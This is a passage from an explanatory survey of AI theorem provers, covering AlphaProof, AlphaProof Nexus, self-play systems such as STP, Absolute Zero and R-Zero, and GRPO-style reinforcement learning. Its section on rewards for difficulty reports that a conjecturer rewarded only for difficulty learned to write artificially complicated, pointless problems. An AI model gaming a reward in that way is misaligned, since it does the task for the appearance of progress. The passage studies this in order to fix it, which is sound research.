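Chen and Jiang put AlphaProof's training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Later work suggests that a prover can learn much of what AlphaProof learned with less computing power. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open prover that used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power and then proved 50.8% of a standard set of competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. *AI for Mathematics* mentions ABEL, an earlier prover that came close to the best results of its time even though its reinforcement learning used only 244 statements.

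### Training on the target

*DeepMind's latest* reports that after a few weeks of training, AlphaProof did well on most school-competition benchmarks but still failed on the hardest problems. To tackle those, DeepMind used test-time training, in which the system keeps learning while it works on a single problem.

A language model first writes many variants of the target, thousands according to Domrigby's notes. Some drop a condition or treat a special case, while others generalise the statement, carry it over to a similar setting or change a detail. The training loop then runs as before, but on the variants and the target instead of the 80 million general statements.

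A toy example shows why this can help. Suppose the target is to prove that 6 divides n³ + 5n for every natural number n, and that every attempt so far has failed. (Any modern prover can do this one at once.) The variants might be:

- 6 divides n³ + 5n when n = 4
- 2 divides n³ + 5n for every n
- 3 divides n³ + 5n for every n
- 6 divides n³ + 11n for every n
- 12 divides n³ + 5n for every n

The first variant is a calculation, 84 = 6 × 14, and the prover learns little from it. On the second, the search eventually tries splitting the numbers into even and odd, and both cases have short proofs. Training on that proof makes the network more likely to try splitting by remainder on similar goals. So on the third variant, the network suggests early on splitting n by its remainder after division by 3, and the prover completes all three cases. The fourth is about as hard as the target and doesn't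 help yet. The fifth is false, since n = 1 gives 6, and the prover finds this counterexample quickly.

When the prover returns to the target theorem, the network suggests splitting n by its remainder after division by 6. That leaves six small calculations, which complete the proof. The prover has been given no new fact about n³ + 5n, but a tactic it would rarely have tried before is now among the first it tries.

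The changes apply only to that one target. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blogger's analysis of the contest proofs, compares the procedure to a person who is stuck and tries a slightly different problem. The procedure is self-play in the broad sense, because the system produces its own challenges, but they all derive from a problem that a person chose. Conjecturer-and-solver systems also train the part that writes the problems. AlphaProof instead gets many variants from a language model, and the prover's attempts show which are useful. Others have since borrowed the idea, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that an extension of Kimina-Prover, an open prover, also trains at test time.

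### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's systems solved four of the six and scored 28 of 42 points. That score was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions.

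AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the fourth problem, in geometry, in 19 seconds. It uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines to draw and a symbolic engine to work out what follows from them. DeepMind used a second program because Mathlib had little of the plane geometry that Olympiad problems need. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof took up to three days on its problems and trained on variants of them during the contest, so the score is not comparable with a student's.

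One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It concerns functions on the rational numbers for which, at every pair of inputs, at least one of two equations holds. A person would normally start by proving general facts about such a function, for instance that it never takes the same value twice, and build on those. Lemmata found that AlphaProof proved no such facts and instead worked through a very long set of cases, which the blogger called "a complete grind".

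Problem 2 asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The trick is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. AlphaProof found this trick, and its proof is close to one of the official solutions. Lemmata gave the trick as a hint to o4-mini-high, a general language model from 2025 that had failed without it, and the model then wrote a valid proof. Both solutions belong at the second step of the scale from retrieval to new concepts, which is applying a known technique to a new problem.

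The Lean code, however, looks like nothing a person would write. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Floris van Doorn pointed out that the proof for Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the inductive step is trivial. Other proofs fit a great deal into a single tactic, perhaps partly because the reward subtracts one point per tactic, whatever its length. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, concluded that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to Gemini reading human proofs. That is a fair description of the style, which the network cannot have copied from Mathlib, but the mathematical ideas are much more familiar than the code.

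General language models passed AlphaProof's score within a year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) dates their first gold-medal performance to July 2025. That year Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean, and scored 35 of 42 points within the students' time limit.

### How much came from people

AlphaZero started from the rules of a game. AlphaProof started from a good deal more:

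- 300 billion tokens of mathematics and code, nearly all of it presumably written by people
- 300,000 proof steps from human proofs in Lean
- Lean itself, with its built-in tactics for routine algebra and inequalities, and the definitions and theorems of Mathlib, which any proof may cite
- about 1 million problems in prose
- a translator that DeepMind made from Gemini, and so from human text, and trained on worked translations
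- a language model to write the variants for test-time training
- for the contest, Lean versions of the problems that DeepMind's staff wrote by hand, which for one of the combinatorics problems took them more than a day
- candidate answers from another language model

Four of the six problems ask for an unknown answer, such as "find all pairs", so a proof needs a proposed answer first. The *Nature* paper, in a passage quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), describes how the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro access to Python and some hand-written examples, and prompted it for hundreds of candidate answers. The candidates always included the right answer. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one. So a general language model, drawing on its pretraining, guessed the answers, and AlphaProof, which had learned by trial and error, wrote the proofs.

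AlphaProof had no human proofs of the 80 million practice statements, only Lean's checks of its own attempts. This part of its training resembles AlphaZero's. AlphaProof learned from its own successes how to choose and combine steps, while people supplied the language, the library and the questions. It therefore relied much more on human data than AlphaTensor, whose only examples were random tensors and its own games.

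Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has led much of the work on formalizing research mathematics, admitted on the forum that no such system could ever meet his own standard. If it proves a known theorem, its training data may include the proof, and if it solves a new contest problem, its training data probably covers all the techniques, because IMO problems draw on a small, well-defined list of them. His remaining test was to solve an open problem, and he named the Riemann hypothesis as a ridiculous example.

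### From prover to tool

On open problems, AlphaProof has mostly worked as a component of larger efforts. Google now offers it to partner research institutes as a "formal proof completion system" (*Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*). Morrison predicted this kind of use in 2024. A mathematician in the middle of a larger argument often wants to know whether some small statement is true, and a checked proof of it is useful even if nobody can follow the proof.

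AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026, works similarly, except that a language model makes the requests. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions. The simplest runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which writes Lean code, receives the error messages and tries again. In the second, the copies can also send gaps in the proof to AlphaProof. The third adds an evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve, in which the copies share a pool of proof sketches and a cheaper model ranks them by plausibility and novelty. The full version combines all these features.

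For one problem it solved, the full system received a Lean file that stated the theorem but left out the proof. It broke the proof into six smaller goals and sent some of them to AlphaProof. When a step failed, it divided that step into lemmas and tried to prove those, until every part was proved.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports that Nexus settled 9 of 353 open problems (about 3%) posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures (about 9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of number patterns. Each Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, and two of the nine had been open since 1970. Nexus also answered a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry and improved a known bound in convex optimization.

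People selected the problems, and Lean checked the proofs. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes how its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems, validated the solutions and helped write versions in ordinary prose. The system produced the proofs, working without help for hours or days at a time.

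The team afterwards ran the simplest version, without AlphaProof, on the nine Erdős problems. It proved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. A general language model with Lean's error messages was therefore enough, and a specialised prover trained on 80 million statements at most made the work cheaper. Chaudhuri and colleagues see a general shift from specialised systems toward simple loops of this kind. The result suggests that the tree search and the dedicated network mattered less in 2026 than in 2024, but it is not evidence against reinforcement learning as such, because Gemini's own training includes it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* notes that some open provers have also replaced explicit search with reasoning inside the model.

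### What a proof checker cannot supply

AlphaProof can attempt only problems that can be stated in Lean. In 2024 Buzzard said that even the statements of the interesting conjectures in his field were well beyond Lean, because nobody had yet formalized the objects they involve. He was formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem partly to get those definitions written. This obstacle has shrunk now that an AI system has formalized that theorem, but provers still depend on Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The Decoder reports that Nexus's successes cluster in areas where Mathlib is mature and problems break into manageable parts.

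Some problems that are easy to understand are hard to state in Lean. In Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, a snail crosses a grid with hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. A student can start thinking about strategies immediately, but in Lean somebody must first define an attempt, then what the snail knows after it, and then a strategy as a rule that determines the next attempt from past attempts and knowledge. DeepMind's staff took more than a day to state this problem, and AlphaProof made no progress on it.

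A harder limit concerns problems that need a new definition. AlphaProof can introduce a new object inside a proof. The *Nature* paper includes its solution to a problem from the Putnam, an American university competition, which asks for a proof that a certain map from the plane to itself never sends two points to the same place. The proof assumes that it does, follows the map along the straight line between the two points, and shows that a certain quantity strictly increases on the way, so the map cannot send both points to the same place. AlphaProof came up with the quantity for this proof, but the technique is standard in calculus. Building a theory around a new concept, as Galois did with groups, would mean making definitions that help with no current goal, and AlphaProof is not rewarded for that. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that most of the Erdős problems remained out of Nexus's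 reach, let alone problems that need extensive new theory. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the *Nature* paper also acknowledges limits on other kinds of problems.

Mistranslating a problem into Lean was harmless in training, but it can spoil a result. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh of miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems, which found systematic differences between the Lean statements and the originals. Modern translators seldom write invalid Lean, but their remaining mistakes are harder to see, such as a shifted meaning, a claim that is too strong, or a statement that is true only because it applies to nothing. For example, Lean will accept a proof that all natural numbers below 0 have any given property, because there are no such numbers.

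A prover can expose some of these mistakes, because a flawed statement often has a suspiciously short proof or disproof. Nexus caught several faulty formalizations in the literature this way. This method misses flawed statements that are hard to prove or disprove, so somebody still has to read them.

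## Systems that set their own problems

AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements derived from a million problems that people had written. In strict self-play, a conjecturer writes the problems instead, and training improves both the conjecturer and the solver. A single neural network can play both roles. In principle, the problems would never run out, and they would get harder as the solver improved.

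### Minimo: starting from axioms

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, is a mathematics system that closely resembles AlphaZero. Its network starts with random settings and learns without human proofs. People supply only the axioms of a subject. The researchers tested it on arithmetic, group theory and propositional logic, which is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

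Minimo's network starts with random settings and would normally write gibberish, so a program limits it to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed conjecture. The conjecture may be false or trivial, but it is always meaningful. The same network then guides a tree search for a proof, and the rules of the formal system determine which steps are valid.

In Minimo, a conjecturer learns to write statements that the current solver can prove only with difficulty, and the solver learns from the proofs it finds. Many searches fail, but a failed search often proves other statements along the way. Minimo trains on these statements and their proofs as if they had been the targets.

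After training, Minimo was better than its untrained version at writing hard, true statements and at proving them. Dong and Ma (2025) point out in *STP* that Minimo trained for only five rounds, in a setting with a finite list of possible proof steps, which Lean does not have.

### STP: a conjecturer and a solver in Lean

STP, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, starts from a language model that can already write Lean. Dong and Ma trained it further on human proofs from Mathlib, for both roles. To teach conjecturing, they took pairs of theorems from the same library file whose proofs use the same lemma, and trained the model to write the second theorem when shown the first. Self-play then repeats these steps:

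1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the system has already proved, its proof and a lemma from that proof. It writes a related conjecture.
2. The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. It also makes 32 attempts at each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated from prose.
3. Lean checks every attempt.
4. The solver trains on the correct proofs, leaving out statements that it proves at least half the time.
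5. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the solver proved in one to eight of its 32 attempts, if the proof used the given lemma.

Another rule discards the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, because a long statement with a short proof is usually needlessly complicated. A further rule gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements, so that they don't all end up on one topic.

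STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook after 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. Another team had reached the previous best, 13.2%, without a conjecturer, using the same cycle of proving and retraining as Polu and colleagues. On the competition benchmark miniF2F, STP proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, against 54.9% for a sister model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. STP proved 61.1% when Dong and Ma left the benchmarks' practice problems out of its self-play. It proved only eight of 644 university competition problems, though the previous best was six.

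The gain came mostly from wasting fewer attempts. In a parallel experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, Dong and Ma examined the solver after it had stalled on LeanWorkbook. Of its 2.5 million attempts at the roughly 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000. Meanwhile, it proved at least 47% of its own conjectures, and it could learn from each of those proofs.

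The conjectures are modest. STP generalized the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1 to the claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every n ≥ 1, and the proof uses similar techniques. STP also conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, which is roughly what the starting theorem stated, so STP had weakened a known fact. Dong and Ma call this conjecture somewhat unusual but suggest it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

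### Absolute Zero: programming puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, dropped the collection of human problems too. Their system trains one language model in both roles, on puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle has three parts: a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. Here is a made-up example:

```
def f(xs):
    return sum(x * x for x in xs if x % 2)
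```

The program adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list, so the input `[1, 2, 3]` gives 10. The model can set itself three kinds of puzzle from this. It can give the program and the input and ask for the output. It can give the program and the output and ask for an input that produces it, such as `[1, 3]`. Or it can give inputs with their outputs and ask for the program.

As conjecturer, the model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and is told to write a different one. Python runs each new puzzle's program to discard any that crash and to find the correct answer to the rest. As solver, the model earns 1 for a right answer. As conjecturer, it earns 1 minus the share of attempts to solve the puzzle that succeed, or nothing if none do.

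Although the puzzles were all about code, the models improved at mathematics. The average score on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in coding. Ordinary reinforcement learning on human-collected coding problems raised the mathematics scores of coding models by only 0.65 points on average. Larger models also gained more from self-play. Across mathematics and coding together, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-curated problems.

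The "zero" in the name refers to data added after pretraining. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a system could learn without human data. A higher test score also does not show whether training added a skill or brought out one the model had gained in pretraining but was not using. The same doubt applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in general.

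### What a reward for difficulty does

All three systems try to give the solver problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. R-Zero, another 2025 system, has the simplest version of this idea. If the solver's success rate on a problem is p, the conjecturer earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where |p − 1/2| is the distance between p and one half. The reward is highest when the solver gets the problem right half the time.

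For p = 0.05 the distance is 0.45, and the reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For p = 0.5 the distance is 0 and the reward is 1. For p = 0.95 the distance is again 0.45, so the reward is 0.1. Absolute Zero and STP favour harder problems:

| Success rate p | R-Zero's formula | Absolute Zero | Does STP's conjecturer train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
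| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

In practice the system has to estimate p from a few attempts, which changes the incentive. If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem whose true success rate is 0.05, it fails all eight about two-thirds of the time, and the conjecturer then gets no reward. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the average reward for such a problem is about 0.29 instead of 0.95, and the highest average reward goes to problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

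If training raises the solver's success rate on a problem from 0.5 to 0.95, the conjecturer's reward under R-Zero's formula drops from 1 to 0.1, and the conjecturer has to write a harder problem to get the same reward.

R-Zero has a further weakness because no program checks its answers. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), R-Zero's p is the share of attempts that gave the solver's most common answer. A question that always draws the same wrong answer therefore counts as too easy, while a badly worded question that splits the solver's attempts between two answers earns the maximum reward. When Lean or Python checks the answers, p at least measures the share of correct solutions.

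### Hard and pointless

Even a perfect measure of difficulty doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. Suppose the solver can prove each of two unrelated theorems 70% of the time. R-Zero's formula gives each a reward of 0.6. If the conjecturer joins them with "and", the solver proves both about 49% of the time, assuming its successes on the two are independent. The joined statement gets a reward of 0.98, although it adds nothing to the separate theorems. The conjecturer can repeat this indefinitely with new pairs.

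In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play in Lean for much longer than earlier teams had. A conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty learned to write artificially complicated problems, and the solver then stopped improving. In one long run, more than 80% of the conjectures ended in a list of alternatives ("A or B or C"), and the conclusions became very long.

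Their remedy is to add a third role, the Guide. For each target problem that the solver has not yet solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related one. The Guide, a language model, scores the new problem from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to problems that are relevant to the target and clearly stated, with a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions. The conjecturer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. For example, a convoluted problem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.75, but a Guide score of 0.1 reduces the conjecturer's reward to 0.075. A clear problem proved in four of eight attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.5, and with a Guide score of 0.9 the conjecturer's reward is 0.45.

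Bailey and colleagues tested self-play, with the system setting its own exercises, on 3,323 Lean problems from school to undergraduate level. In fewer than 80 rounds, the system passed the level at which they projected ordinary reinforcement learning would stop improving. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the problems than a model with 671 billion that made four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained on these same problems and attempted each about 1,600 times. Still, it shows that self-made exercises can help a system solve problems that it could not solve by repeated attempts alone. The problem variants that AlphaProof generated served the same purpose at the 2024 Olympiad.

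Much of the judgment came from people. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long trial run, noted their faults and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those faults. The human targets also mattered, because the conjecturer's output degenerated again when it wrote problems without seeing an unsolved target.

Counting the theorems a system can prove doesn't show whether they are interesting either. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li model mathematics as a network in which two theorems are linked if any solver finds them about equally hard. They prove that if the network is well enough connected, a conjecturer that moves at random from theorem to theorem is enough to make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. But the growth could consist entirely of longer and longer arithmetic exercises.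 They propose measuring how many further theorems lie within a few steps of what the solver can prove. A solver that knows six theorems in two distant areas then scores higher than one that knows six in the same area. This measure rewards variety, which is closer to interest than difficulty is, but a varied set of theorems can still be uninteresting.

### Can a program recognise an interesting theorem?

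People were trying to write down what makes mathematics interesting long before language models. In 1977, a program called AM explored elementary set theory and number theory with 243 hand-written rules of thumb. HR, a program from 2000, scored concepts by simple measures, such as how few steps it took to build them.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to learn such a measure instead. Their system, FERMAT, starts with a few notions and builds new ones by fixed operations. One operation, for example, turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", the definition of "x divides y". Other operations turn definitions into conjectures, and an automatic prover tries to settle them. Since there are too many combinations to explore, a scoring program selects which concepts to develop next.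 A language model evolved that program using the FunSearch method.

FERMAT was tested on how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book it could find in a minute. Starting from basic arithmetic, it found an average of 4.4 when choosing at random, 8.6 with the best of HR's measures, and 22 to 24 with the evolved measures. It arrived at powers and prime numbers by itself, but seldom found the right conjectures about them. By the time it reached the primes, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could hardly develop the primes further. The best measures also scored equality too highly, which led to many empty statements.

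In FERMAT, learned measures of interest worked better than hand-written ones, but the system was rewarded for rediscovering textbook concepts from a list that people had made. Nobody knows whether the same measures would identify a valuable concept that no textbook contains.

Usefulness in later proofs is a more promising signal, because it needs no such list. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) gave a small neural network three axioms of propositional logic and one rule, that Y follows from X and "X implies Y". The network has seven moves per attempt, each of which either brings in an axiom or applies the rule. As in Minimo, any theorem it reaches becomes a training example and a future goal, even if it was trying to prove a different one.

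After each stage of training, the program chooses theorems to keep as lemmas. It drops any theorem that is a special case of another, ranks the rest by how rarely the network proves them again, and adds the highest-ranked ones as new moves. A result that took seven moves to prove now takes one, so the network can reach theorems whose full proofs would be far too long. Over six stages, the program kept 38 lemmas.

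The network discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 exercises from a 1952 logic textbook. GPT-5, at its highest effort setting, proved about 7 of the 30 with one attempt at each. The numbers are too small, and the conditions too different, to rank the two. Adding the 38 lemmas to GPT-5's prompt was a better test, and it raised GPT-5's success rate. This shows that the lemmas' usefulness can be measured and that they can help a very different system.

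Useful lemmas are not always interesting. One that helped GPT-5 is just the second axiom with an unnecessary extra assumption in front. It saves steps, but a person would be unlikely to publish it. Propositional logic is also a very easy test of the idea, since a truth table can in principle settle every statement in it. Ota and colleagues leave richer systems, such as set theory, to future work. They also describe an earlier project by Kasriel and colleagues that had a language model judge which theorems looked useful. That method is easier to apply to advanced mathematics, but the model's judgment comes from human writing.

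### The case for learning from experience

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained on human data is running up against a limit. Training has used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that can still improve a strong system, and by definition that data doesn't contain new theorems. Progress therefore needs data that improves as the system does, which they think a system can produce by acting, seeing what happens and learning from it. Their mathematical example is AlphaProof, which by their count generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it had seen. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver likewise said that giving AI what people already know doesn't answer how it can learn for itself.

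Silver and Sutton also object to human scoring, which they say imposes an "impenetrable ceiling" because a system cannot learn a strategy that its human judges underrate. They want rewards that come from the consequences of an action, such as a measured change in a patient's heart rate. A proof checker can supply this kind of reward, since Lean accepts a valid proof however strange it looks to a mathematician.

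Dong and Ma argue more specifically that a solver is unlikely to learn university techniques by practising on school problems, and that there are probably too few stated open problems to train on. On this view, a system that learns only from problems people have written will eventually run out of useful ones.

Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. Heart rate can show whether a treatment worked, but no measurement shows whether a theorem matters. Mathematicians judge that, and they disagree about the criteria. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention surprising links between fields, depth and generality, and unexpected uses outside mathematics. A system that ignored human questions could prove valid theorems indefinitely without producing one that mathematicians had reason to read. Every system in this section was also evaluated on problems that people wrote, so a conjecturer would have earned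 no points for inventing a beautiful but unfamiliar theory.

However, if people judge what is interesting, the system is again limited by what they can recognize as valuable. In 1831 the French Academy of Sciences rejected the paper in which Galois set out his theory of equations. A reward based on its referees' opinion would have discouraged the kind of work that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

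Another of their arguments is weaker in mathematics than elsewhere. They point out that a system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that only experiments could have corrected it. Old theorems don't need correcting in this way, because a valid proof stays valid. But a system could inherit mathematicians' habits in choosing which questions to ask and which methods to try first.

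Human questions need not limit the methods a system uses to answer them. Silver and Sutton allow that a small amount of human data can set the goal for a large amount of independent learning. The results of Bailey and colleagues are consistent with this view, since their conjecturer did best when people supplied the targets and it supplied the steps in between. Only small experiments have tested the stronger claim that a system could build worthwhile mathematics from axioms alone. Minimo and the system of Ota and colleagues stayed at the level of textbook exercises, but they used tiny networks and little computing power by the standards of 2026.

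### Open problems

None of these systems has solved a notable open problem. STP, Absolute Zero and the system of Bailey and colleagues were all tested on problems with known answers, and FERMAT's successes were rediscoveries. AlphaProof Nexus did settle open problems, but people had posed them.

The closest thing to an exception is a system in which a language model writes conjectures and tries to prove them in Lean, learning from earlier proofs in its prompt. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that the system rediscovered a research-level theorem. The researchers acknowledge that the statements they highlight were fairly natural to conjecture, and say the next step is to generate deeper conjectures.

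AI companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether self-set problems contributed to any of the 2026 proofs, or how much.

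## Language models trained with verifiable rewards: new skills or old ones

As with Absolute Zero, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which drives much of the recent progress in language models that reason, adds new skills or only brings out existing ones. If RLVR only brings out skills from pretraining, a trained model needs fewer tries to find what its base model would eventually find. If RLVR can add new skills, a trained model might write proofs that its base model would practically never write.

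### How GRPO uses a group of answers

Most RLVR experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
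3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which measures how far its score lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

The formula for the advantage is:

```
advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores
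```

Suppose the problem asks for the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ on division by 13, which is 9, and two of the model's eight answers are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other groups of eight work out like this:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
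|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the other seven are wrong. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full quantity that training maximizes, averaged over the group:

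```
min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL
```

A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the adjusted network divided by its probability under the network that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a wrong answer's by more than 20%, doesn't improve the objective any further. This limits how much one small group can change the model. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference version, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

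An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model will do. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of the model's answers to the same problem, so training takes much less computation. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

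GRPO gives one score to the whole answer, so a flawless derivation and a lucky guess get the same advantage. Every sentence in an answer gets that advantage too, including any wrong step that didn't affect the final result.

### Counting tries

Researchers usually test for new skills with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds on 1% of tries therefore has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries, but someone who tests it only once will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem.

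The same arithmetic limits training. At 1% per try, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer and teach the model nothing.

Pass@k with a large k can show that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems even though its average success rate has risen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average chance of solving a problem in one try (pass@1) has risen from 5.5% to 45%, but its average chance in 256 tries (pass@256) has fallen from about 96% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of polarization to explain why trained models can do worse than their base models when both get many tries.

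### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, giving each model up to 1,024 tries per problem. Most of the models for mathematics came from an open project that had applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion). The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition. They also tested models for programming and for problems with pictures.

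With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. When the models had tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook the trained ones on every mathematical benchmark, and the results for code and pictures were similar. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

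Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the share of problems the model solved in one try rose by about three percentage points, while the share it solved within 256 tries fell by more than four. Models trained with five other algorithms solved between 67.0% and 69.7% within 256 tries, so the decline was not specific to GRPO.

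Given many tries at the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. In a check of only two problems, the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR selects reasoning the base model can already produce and adds no new reasoning. A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, supports this. After training on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than its base version however many tries each was given. A network of that size could therefore learn abilities that RLVR had not taught it.

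One proposed explanation is that a language model, unlike AlphaZero, needs pretraining to get any reward at all. Its attempts then stay close to what pretraining made likely, so reinforcement learning strengthens those attempts.

Later work has found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a roughly three-dollar experiment on Qwen3-14B, in which training raised the success rate on a single try (pass@1) by 2.1 points, but the base model did better when each model had 64 tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RLVR and right after it. With 64 tries per problem, the base model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5%, so training had made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

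### What a limit on tries can show

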